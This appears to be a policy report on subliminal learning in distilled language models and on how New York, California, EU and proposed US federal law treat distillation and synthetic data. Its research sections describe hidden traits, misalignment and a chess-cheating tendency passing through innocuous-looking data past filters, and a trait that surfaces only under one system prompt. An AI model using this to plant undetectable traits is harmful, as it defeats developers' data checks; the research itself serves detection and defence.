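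A made-up model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Its score for "owl" is $a + b$, its score for the number 087 is $a$, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to score "owl" higher raises both weights to 0.1, so its owl score rises to 0.2 and its score for 087 rises to 0.1. Training the student to match only the teacher's score for 087 raises the student's $a$ to 0.1. This also raises its owl score to 0.1, half the teacher's.

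A student from another family might have an owl score of $b - a$. Copying the same score for 087 would then lower its owl score to −0.1. In a real network, the weights determine how these scores are connected, so the two models need to start from the same weights.

The theorem's assumptions are quite restrictive. Both models must have the same architecture and starting weights, each must take a single small training step, and the student must be trained with a suitable imitation loss, such as squared error. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

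Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the teacher in the owl experiment, because that teacher got its trait from a written instruction, which leaves the weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect from teachers they had fine-tuned to have the trait, and those teachers fit the theorem better.

Real training takes thousands of steps, and Zhang and Chen point out that the later ones aren't guaranteed to stay aligned with the teacher. In their experiments with small networks, the student's performance rose as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, then fell once the teacher had moved too far.

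*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines subliminal learning over many training steps. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

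The student model saw no digits in training, yet it correctly identified 55% of test digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. This is more surprising than an earlier result from Hinton and colleagues, whose student model recognised the digit 3 without having seen one, because that model was trained to match its teacher's digit probabilities.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would help the student copy the extra outputs with the direction that would help it recognise digits. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the extra outputs just as well as before. The whole effect seems to come from this tiny but persistent overlap, at least in this network.

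*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for the same set-up. It also explains that random noise works better than real images because noise activates every part of the network, so the teacher's training is more likely to affect the outputs the student copies.

### When it works and when it doesn't

The effect is less consistent in language models than in that small network. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but in an open-weight Qwen model they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teacher models given a written instruction passed on a preference in only one of four models tested. Transfer also failed for a more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans".

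In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how many directions it can change the model in. They found the strongest effect at intermediate ranks and no effect when they trained all the model's weights.

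Feng and colleagues later overturned that conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, and it was far too low for the smallest add-ons. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced strong transfer.

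Feng and colleagues suspect that simplicity explains this. A model with plenty of freedom and little data can memorise the lists, but one with less freedom, or more lists to learn, can fit them all only through a simpler change. A preference for cats may be such a change.

This result complicates testing a dataset by training a model on it, because the same file can look harmless with one training method and pass on a trait with another. A developer who tests 10,000 examples by training all of a model's weights would learn little about what happens when a customer uses LoRA, which is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

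Tests of the student can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in up to 98% of answers with that instruction, but in about 1% with Qwen's usual instruction, below the original model's 9%.

### What the numbers contain

Researchers have proposed several explanations of where the signal is. An early explanation was that some words and numbers are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. Later work found that transfer continues without the entangled numbers. Transfer depends heavily on a few points in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that excluding those tokens from training mostly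 removes the effect.

Blank and colleagues explain how such tokens could teach a preference. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The easiest way for the student to imitate the teacher's lists is to learn nearly the same vector, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

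This also largely explains why traits fail to transfer between unrelated models. Blank and colleagues found that a model's steering vector helped predict number lists written by the same model, but OLMo's vectors worsened predictions of Qwen's lists.

But a single vector probably isn't the full explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues transferred a skill that was harder to reproduce with one. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining 11,000 answers.

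| Model | Letter-counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 27.3% |
| Qwen student of an ordinary Qwen model | 26.6% |
| Qwen student of the letter-counting model | 44.1% |
| The same, with LoRA limited to the attention layers | 59.8% |
| Nemotron student of an ordinary Qwen model | 9.5% or lower |
| Nemotron student of the letter-counting model | 9.5% |

The control student, trained on the ordinary Qwen model's answers, got worse by less than a point, so training on everyday requests doesn't explain the gain. Nemotron, a model from another family, learned essentially nothing from the letter-counting model's answers, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its own control. It was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

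The best steering vector Dubiński and colleagues found brought Qwen's accuracy to only 48.8%. They also transferred some conditional behaviour and a tendency to cheat in a chess game. They present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not that it happens in commercial training. In several experiments, they gave the student the teacher's token probabilities, and they got one of their gains by limiting LoRA to the attention layers, which few developers would do in practice.

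### How this differs from ordinary distillation

Training on answers from DeepSeek's R1 improved reasoning in Qwen and Llama models, even though they don't share R1's base model. This worked because the answers contained worked solutions, which any capable model could learn from. Subliminal learning transfers traits that don't appear in the text, and it works mainly between models that share a base model. It therefore can't explain how a Chinese company would gain coding skill from Claude, and the fact that a preference for owls didn't transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen isn't evidence against the accusations of distillation.

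Another kind of transfer falls somewhere between the two. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered ordinary requests, and a filter removed any answer that mentioned the country. The preference still reached students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and models could often spot. This transfer looks more like ordinary learning from a badly filtered dataset.

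Researchers have also found that training on harmless-looking outputs can raise a model's capability in sensitive fields.

Developers are most exposed to subliminal learning when they train on their own models' outputs, as all the leading companies do. To make R1, for example, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on reasoning written by a model built on V3-Base. The teacher and student shared the kind of starting point that makes subliminal learning possible, though nobody has shown that an unwanted trait passed between them. Two unrelated companies can be in the same position if both build on the same open-weight Qwen model and one sells data to the other.

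### Why filtering is not enough

Filtering synthetic data by what its sentences mean can't remove a signal that isn't in their meaning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this by having a teacher model with a favourite animal reword existing sentences. Strict checks confirmed that each new version kept the original meaning. Student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. A person reading the data would have expected no change in the first case and a decrease in the second.

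*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that filters failed to stop misalignment. The researchers used a Google Gemini model to remove misaligned answers, but students still became misaligned, though less so than their teachers. In on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers, a filter that removed 15% to 20% of the samples did not change the final rate of misalignment.

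Better tools may help find hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written instruction that would account for a dataset. The method recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers another method, which can be used without knowing in advance which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify traits from the changes in a student model's weights, without seeing the data.

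Detecting a trait is easier than removing it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that removing as little as 10% of the examples could undo much of the effect, but did not do so consistently. The most effective filter worked on individual tokens and required comparison teachers with different traits, which someone buying a dataset from a stranger won't have. A tool that has found some hidden traits also can't be used to certify that a dataset is free of them.

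### Recording where data came from

If reading a dataset can't show that it is safe, its history matters more. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests that tracking the data's origin and testing the model that wrote it may still work where filters fail. The experiments indicate what a useful record of that origin would contain.

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model and version that wrote the data | Someone can test that model for unwanted traits |
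| The base model behind it | Transfer is much stronger when the student shares it |
| Any instruction or fine-tuning given to the writer | The love of owls came from an instruction that never appeared in the data |
| How people or programs selected the examples | Selection alone can change a student's preferences |

Selecting training data can change a model's traits even when no AI model wrote the data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers from an ordinary program instead of a teacher model. They changed the models' favourite animals by choosing which numbers to leave out. Their results are preliminary, and the numbers that worked varied from model to model. Selecting examples from an existing set of human preferences can also pass on a trait, in that case even to unrelated models. A record stating that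 no AI model wrote the data would be accurate in both cases but would omit the selection.

Suppose a buyer wants to fine-tune a Qwen model on customer-service conversations from a data vendor. If the vendor's records show that a Llama model wrote them, subliminal transfer is unlikely, and the buyer can concentrate on the conversations' visible content. If a Qwen model altered by another company wrote them, the buyer should test that model or have an unaltered copy of Qwen write new conversations. Without a record of which model was used, the buyer can't tell which case applies. Keeping that record would take the vendor little effort, since it already knows which model it used.

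Paraphrasing the data with another model is a possible fallback, because it has destroyed the signal in some experiments. But the paraphrasing model can pass on its own traits if it shares a base model with the student, so the record would have to include that model too.

Records won't help much with text that developers collect from the web, such as the ChatGPT answers in DeepSeek's pre-training data. But subliminal learning probably matters least for such text, because developers mostly use it to pre-train new models, which start from random weights and so don't share a starting point with the models that wrote the text.

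A bigger difficulty is that a record's accuracy depends on what its writer knows and is willing to disclose. A vendor that used Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms has a reason to leave the name out of the record, and researchers have the same reason to leave it out of their papers. Even an honest vendor may not know which closed models share a base, because that information belongs to the provider.

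## New York and the European Union: laws that count distillation and synthetic data

Governments could require developers to record which models generated their training data, but New York and the European Union have dealt with distillation and synthetic data mainly to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. Their main measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Distillation makes this a less reliable sign of what a model can do, because the student model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher.

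### New York's $5 million clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The signed text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled, at a compute cost above $5 million, from such a model.

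The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" in which a developer uses a larger model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Output includes plain text, so the definition covered distillation through an API.

Lawyers could have argued over most of those words. Developers who merge specialist models usually use teachers that are the same size as the student, not "larger". DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model scored below R1 on all four tests, and the Act didn't define how close two models' capabilities had to be to count as "similar". Learning from a teacher's grades during reinforcement learning arguably isn't supervised learning.

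The $5 million covered only the student's final training run, priced at average US cloud rates. The cost of generating the training data didn't count, whether the developer ran the teacher itself or paid another company for the answers.

The Act's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that only distilled models would have needed about 20 student models at $5 million each to reach that threshold. The distillation clause would therefore have mattered most to companies like Google and OpenAI when they distilled their own models. Without it, such a company might have needed a safety plan for its largest model but not for the cheaper version sold alongside it.

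Two less noticed parts of the signed text could have affected distillation by outsiders. Large developers had to describe how they tested whether a frontier model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Developers also had to report unauthorised use of a frontier model within 72 hours if it demonstrated an increased risk of such harm. Zhipu's attempt to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 might have been reportable, but ordinary coding requests probably wouldn't have been.

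### What the amendment removed

Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators finished the rewrite on 11 March 2026 and she signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

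The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the whole article. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever it cost. The new text omits the $5 million clause, the definition of distillation, and the provisions on reuse and unauthorised use. Developers must still report unauthorised access to a model's weights if it results in death or injury, but distilling a model through its API doesn't involve access to the weights.

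The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. On a literal reading, the distillation clause seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The state's published code, New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), gives that date and doesn't mention distillation. The state opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

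It isn't clear that anyone objected strongly to this clause. Hochul's complaint was about the whole bill, and the final version was meant to hold "the biggest developers accountable", a phrase quoted in Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, still included the clause in its summary of reports on the deal between Hochul and legislators. The clause may have disappeared simply because legislators copied their new definition from California, which had no equivalent.

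Eden, in *New York’s RAISE Act*, called the clause a "trap" for start-ups. His example is a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then needs written safety protocols, annual reviews and an incident reporting system designed for much bigger businesses.

The Act didn't apply to the start-up, though the objection would be good if it had. The company hadn't spent $100 million on frontier models, so it wasn't a large developer under the signed text. It also wouldn't meet the $500 million revenue test in Eden's own summary of the law.

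A more serious problem is that a developer who distils a closed model usually can't find out whether training the teacher model took 10²⁶ operations, or how much it cost. The clause also gave developers another reason not to disclose which models they distilled. Eden's stronger argument is that New York has no practical way to enforce the law against a Chinese company with no presence in the US.

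The main argument for the clause is that developers could otherwise easily avoid a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could improve a model below the threshold by distillation instead of training a bigger one, and perhaps get the same abilities without crossing the threshold. A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Levi and colleagues report that some safety advocates complained that the amendments as a whole weakened the Act. The distillation clause was poorly worded, but it addressed a real gap, which the amendment leaves open.

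### California's rule for later training

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope, apart from a few New York qualifiers such as an exemption for academic research.

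Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model in both states. If only the original run counted, the developer could keep that run just below the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards.

Neither definition mentions synthetic data. The compute a model uses to generate text during reinforcement learning presumably counts as part of its training. But if a separate teacher model generates a dataset beforehand, the compute it uses isn't obviously part of a training run or a modification.

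Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. It probably doesn't apply to most of them, because a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand letters will use far less.

### How the European Commission counts

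The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold than either state does. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model also presents "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

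For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the model's weights, so generating synthetic data matters only for the higher one. There, the Commission counts all operations that contributed to the model's abilities, including those used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. This covers discarded data too, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count the operations for all 100.

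The guidelines leave out several other kinds of computing:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public data
- training the teacher, or "parent model", used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- testing a model without improving it
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if the developer throws away the results

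The last of these is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded answers. A developer that generated a million bad answers, changed its prompt and started again would presumably prefer to classify the first million as an experiment.

The exclusion of the teacher's training matters most for distillation. If a developer starts from another model's weights, the Commission counts the computing that produced them. It does not count that computing if the developer instead trains a new student model on text the other model generated.

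The rules may apply differently to companies that distil their own models. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. This approach might stop a company from escaping its duties by releasing only a smaller version of a powerful model. But if the company pre-trains the smaller model from scratch, it could argue that it has made a new model.

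### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant compute threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

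A modifier that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes and training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier also takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the new model. Who controls the weights may affect who counts as the modifier. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI keeps the weights, which is a reason to treat OpenAI, rather than the customer, as the modifier.

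Distillation can require far less computing than the one-third test sets as its threshold. To become the provider of one model in the guidelines, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on about 6 trillion more. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so a single pass through them would use less than a thousandth of the computing required. Yet after training on those examples, DeepSeek's smallest student model, about the same size as the one in the guidelines, beat GPT-4o on a difficult maths competition.

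The Commission says a developer that modifies a model should become a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. DeepSeek's training probably did that, judging by maths scores. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a developer as a provider. However, its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning won't make a developer a provider.

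### One student under each law

Suppose a developer trains a student with 10²⁴ operations on 10¹² tokens written by a teacher with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The total is:

$$\underbrace{10^{24}}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12}}_{\text{generating the data}} = 2 \times 10^{24}$$

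New York's original clause was written in dollars, so applying it requires an estimate of the training run's cost. The Commission estimates that 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips provide about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, training the student model would take roughly 560,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.7 million, assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour. The table assumes that the developer kept the synthetic data private and sells the student in New York, California and the EU.

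| Law | What counts | The student's figure | Threshold | Does the developer have duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, as signed in December 2025 | Cost of the final training run | About $1.7 million | $5 million, plus $100 million spent on frontier models | No |
| New York from January 2027, and California's SB 53 | Original training and later modifications | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | No |
| EU, general-purpose model | Operations that update the weights | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Yes |
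| EU, systemic risk | The above plus private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | No extra duties, unless the Commission designates the model |

The student model reaches 1% of the threshold in New York and California, and would reach only 2% if both states counted synthetic data. The original New York clause would not have covered it either, unless chips had cost about $9 an hour and the developer had already spent heavily on frontier models.

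The EU result depends heavily on how the developer chose its data. Suppose the teacher wrote ten times as much text and the developer kept only the best tenth. The student would train on the same number of tokens, but generation would take 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk. This makes some sense, because carefully selected answers probably produce a better student.

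It makes less sense that publishing all the synthetic data would bring the total back down to 10²⁴. The student would be exactly as capable as before, and other developers could train on the same data without counting the compute used to generate it.

A developer that distils a closed model would also struggle to do this calculation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the number of active parameters in their leading models. If the teacher had five times as many active parameters as the developer guessed, generating the data would take five times as many operations as the developer estimated.

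Whichever figure the developer uses, it leaves out most of the computing behind the student's ability. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the student could gain much of the teacher's ability with a counted total 250 times smaller. A developer without a teacher might need far more computing to reach the same level. In that case, the thresholds would impose lighter duties on the developer of the distilled model, even though the two models were equally capable.

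In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This rule could cover a distilled model that the threshold misses. But a student model that is slightly worse than its teacher, or a few months behind the leading models, might not qualify even if it could do serious damage. New York's and California's definitions of a frontier model have no such exception for capable models below the threshold.

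### Duties rather than bans

None of these laws forbids distillation or requires the consent of the teacher's owner. Facts about training determine which developers have duties under them. In the EU, a company that trained the example student on an open-weight model's answers, with permission, would have the same duties under these thresholds as one that trained it on answers obtained from Claude through thousands of false accounts. The second company might have broken a contract or some other law.

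EU law requires the example student's developer to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the developer released the student as a free open-weight model, it could avoid some of these duties but not the copyright policy or the summary. The summary must be sufficiently detailed, so a company that trained mainly on one teacher's answers would struggle to justify omitting that fact.

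Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Because these powers enforce the duties, a company could lose access to the EU market for failing to assess its model's risks, but not simply for having distilled the model.

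New York and California impose lighter duties than the European Union does, and on far fewer models. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both states put obligations only on model developers, so a cloud company that rents chips to a distiller has no obligations under either state's law.

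The original RAISE Act came closest to singling out distillation. Its threshold for a distilled model was $5 million, which buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at $3 per chip-hour, or roughly 3% of the ordinary threshold. But a large developer that crossed it could still have distilled models if it wrote a safety plan and met the other duties. The Act banned only one thing outright, releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however the developer had trained it, and the amendment removed that ban as well. H.R. 8283, by contrast, proposes federal penalties for unauthorised distillation itself.

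## H.R. 8283: a US bill that turns on purpose and permission

Unlike the laws in New York, California and the EU, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, depends on whether the teacher model's owner agreed to the training. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the bill on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page.

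As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the government identify foreign distillers, name them publicly, and consider trade restrictions and sanctions against them. It would not make distillation a crime. The committee may have changed some of the details.

### Whose models, and which foreigners

The bill protects only closed-source models. The owner of such a model keeps private the weights or other information needed to recreate it, and terms of service or a contract govern its use. Customers reach the model through an API or another interface that the owner controls, and they can host it themselves only if the owner allows it. Claude fits this description, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the NSA and its partners included among the models Moonshot had distilled, does not, because anyone can download it.

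The owner must also be a "United States person", so a closed model from a French or Chinese developer gets no protection. An owner can rely on intellectual property, contractual rights, or both. Because contractual rights are enough, the bill avoids the problem that Henderson and Lemley identified, that copyright may protect neither a model's weights nor its outputs.

An "entity of concern" is a foreign person or organisation that meets any of these tests:

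- It is in a country of concern, or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one.
- It operates under the direction or control of such an entity.
- It is carrying out or attempting a model extraction attack on an American closed-source model.

The bill names China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia as countries of concern. The Secretary of State could add others from an existing list of countries under US arms embargoes.

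The last test applies to foreigners in any country, so a Canadian or Japanese company that carries out an attack becomes an entity of concern. Moolenaar, who cosponsored the bill, describes his aim in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* as restricting "China's access to technology through distillation", but the bill's text is much broader.

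### What counts as an attack

A model extraction attack is the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also involve at least one of the following:

- evasion of access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breach of terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model

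Evasion and false credentials are mostly matters of conduct, whereas breach of terms depends on permission. Someone who registers under their own name, pays for access and stays within every usage limit can still commit an attack if the terms forbid the training.

The definition has no minimum number of queries and doesn't depend on how capable or dangerous the student model becomes, so training a small model on 200 answers could qualify.

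The bill applies to people who intend to train another model, whether or not they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign army. Anyone who distils a model has that purpose, including a hospital training a model to sort its letters. The purpose requirement therefore only separates people who train on a model's answers from people who just use or test the model. Among those who train, the bill distinguishes between people who have the owner's permission and people who don't.

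The bill would let officials infer the purpose from all the circumstances, and it lists four signs: the volume, pattern or timing of the queries; their concentration on particular abilities; coordination between accounts; and a match with another model's development timeline. Anthropic had relied on much the same signs in February when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

These signs could easily lead officials to mistake safety testing for an attack. Suppose a Norwegian laboratory tests Claude's hacking skills with 20,000 questions, using several accounts under assumed names to see what an ordinary customer would get. Its queries are numerous, concentrated and coordinated, and it has misrepresented its credentials, but it hasn't committed an attack because it hasn't trained anything.

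The definition could also miss some deliberate distillation, because it depends on "such querying". A company that buys finished transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, hasn't queried the model to get them. Unless it directed the collection, it could argue that it committed no attack.

Finally, the bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. This exclusion applies regardless of the trainer's nationality or how powerful the resulting model is.

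### The list, the export limits and the sanctions

The Secretary of State would have 180 days from enactment to determine which entities of concern had carried out attacks, what methods they used and whether any government had helped them. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days of enactment, then update them every year for three years.

The State Department would have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and organisations it had identified as conducting or directing an attack in the past year. The list could stay online for up to five years. The bill provides no hearing before listing and no procedure for removal. It also bars the department from publishing a model owner's confidential information without the owner's consent, so an accused company might never see the evidence against it.

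Attackers could also end up on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply foreign parties on this list with certain American goods, software and technology. A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add each attacker, along with any affiliate under at least 50% common ownership.

This required vote covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment is finished. If the assessment takes the full 180 days and the vote happens by day 210, the committee will have about 30 days of conduct to consider. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in mid-2026 wouldn't count. Commerce could still add Alibaba under its existing powers, but the bill wouldn't require a vote.

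The bill would allow but not require the President to freeze an attacker's property in the United States and prohibit all dealings with it, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This power would cover attackers found in the first assessment, including those whose attacks predate the bill. Anyone who breached the sanctions would face IEEPA's existing penalties, which run to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. The penalties would apply to an American banker who knowingly moved money for a sanctioned laboratory, for example, but not to distillation itself.

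The bill also targets resellers it calls "fraudulent account network providers", which are foreign entities that knowingly provide accounts that let entities of concern evade a model's location limits. China's "transfer stations" fit that description even if their customers never train a model, because every foreign person in China is an entity of concern. A reseller in Shenzhen could face sanctions for helping hobbyists use Claude to write code. The bill exempts services that only disguise users' locations so they can reach the internet for free expression.

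The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost $35 million through 2031 and create work for the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expects the export controls and sanctions to affect "very few" additional people and entities. If that's right, the government would use only a small part of the power the definitions give it.

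### One dataset, four collectors

Suppose four teams each collect the same 50,000 coding questions with Claude's answers and use them to fine-tune the same open-weight Qwen model, producing identical student models.

| Collector | Model extraction attack? | Entity of concern? | Deciding clause | Exposure under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US start-up selling a rival coding assistant, using its own name | Yes, by breach of terms | No | Only foreigners can be entities of concern | None |
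| British doctoral student with an unreleased research model, using their own name | Depends on Anthropic's terms | Only if it is an attack | Breach of terms, or the exclusion for authorised training | None, or public listing and possible sanctions |
| Chinese laboratory using false accounts | Yes, in all three ways | Yes, by location | False credentials and evasion of geographic limits | Public listing, an Entity List vote and possible sanctions |
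| Partner with Anthropic's written approval | No | Only if it is based in or controlled from a country of concern | Exclusion for authorised training | None |

The start-up breaks Anthropic's ban on training competing models, so its querying meets the definition of an attack. But the bill gives the government no power to act against it, which leaves Anthropic with a contract claim. This is less certain if the start-up has a Chinese parent company, because the bill does not define "United States person".

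The student's unreleased research model probably doesn't compete with Claude, so if the student used the API under Anthropic's business terms, the exclusion applies and there is no attack. But if the student used a personal subscription, the stricter reading of Anthropic's terms for individuals would prohibit training any model. On that reading, the student has committed an attack and is therefore an entity of concern. If the assessment identified the student, the State Department would have to publish their name, though the President could decide against sanctions.

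The data, the purpose and the student model are the same in both versions, which differ only in which of Anthropic's agreements the student accepted. The US government is unlikely to pursue a doctoral student over 50,000 answers, but a university lawyer asked to approve the work would have to mention the possibility, and a cautious one might advise against the project.

The Chinese laboratory is the easy case. It is the only one of the four whose exposure doesn't depend on Anthropic's ban on training, because it also used false credentials.

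The partner is safe under this bill because Anthropic agreed, and that would remain true if the partner were Chinese. An American company could therefore authorise a transfer of capability that the bill would treat as a national security threat if the company had not agreed. However, Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies, and other export laws might block the deal.

A provider could also change foreigners' exposure to sanctions without any vote in Congress. For example, a German start-up that trains a medical model on ChatGPT's answers is closer to breaking OpenAI's terms now that OpenAI has moved into medicine. Under H.R. 8283, it would also be closer to federal sanctions. A provider could protect researchers by adding a sentence to its terms, since the bill recognises any "permitted exception".

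### The Center for Data Innovation's objections

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Center for Data Innovation, July 2026), Maldonado mainly objects to the bill's reliance on private terms of service, which vary between companies, change often and forbid plenty of harmless conduct. Maldonado wants Congress to define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities.

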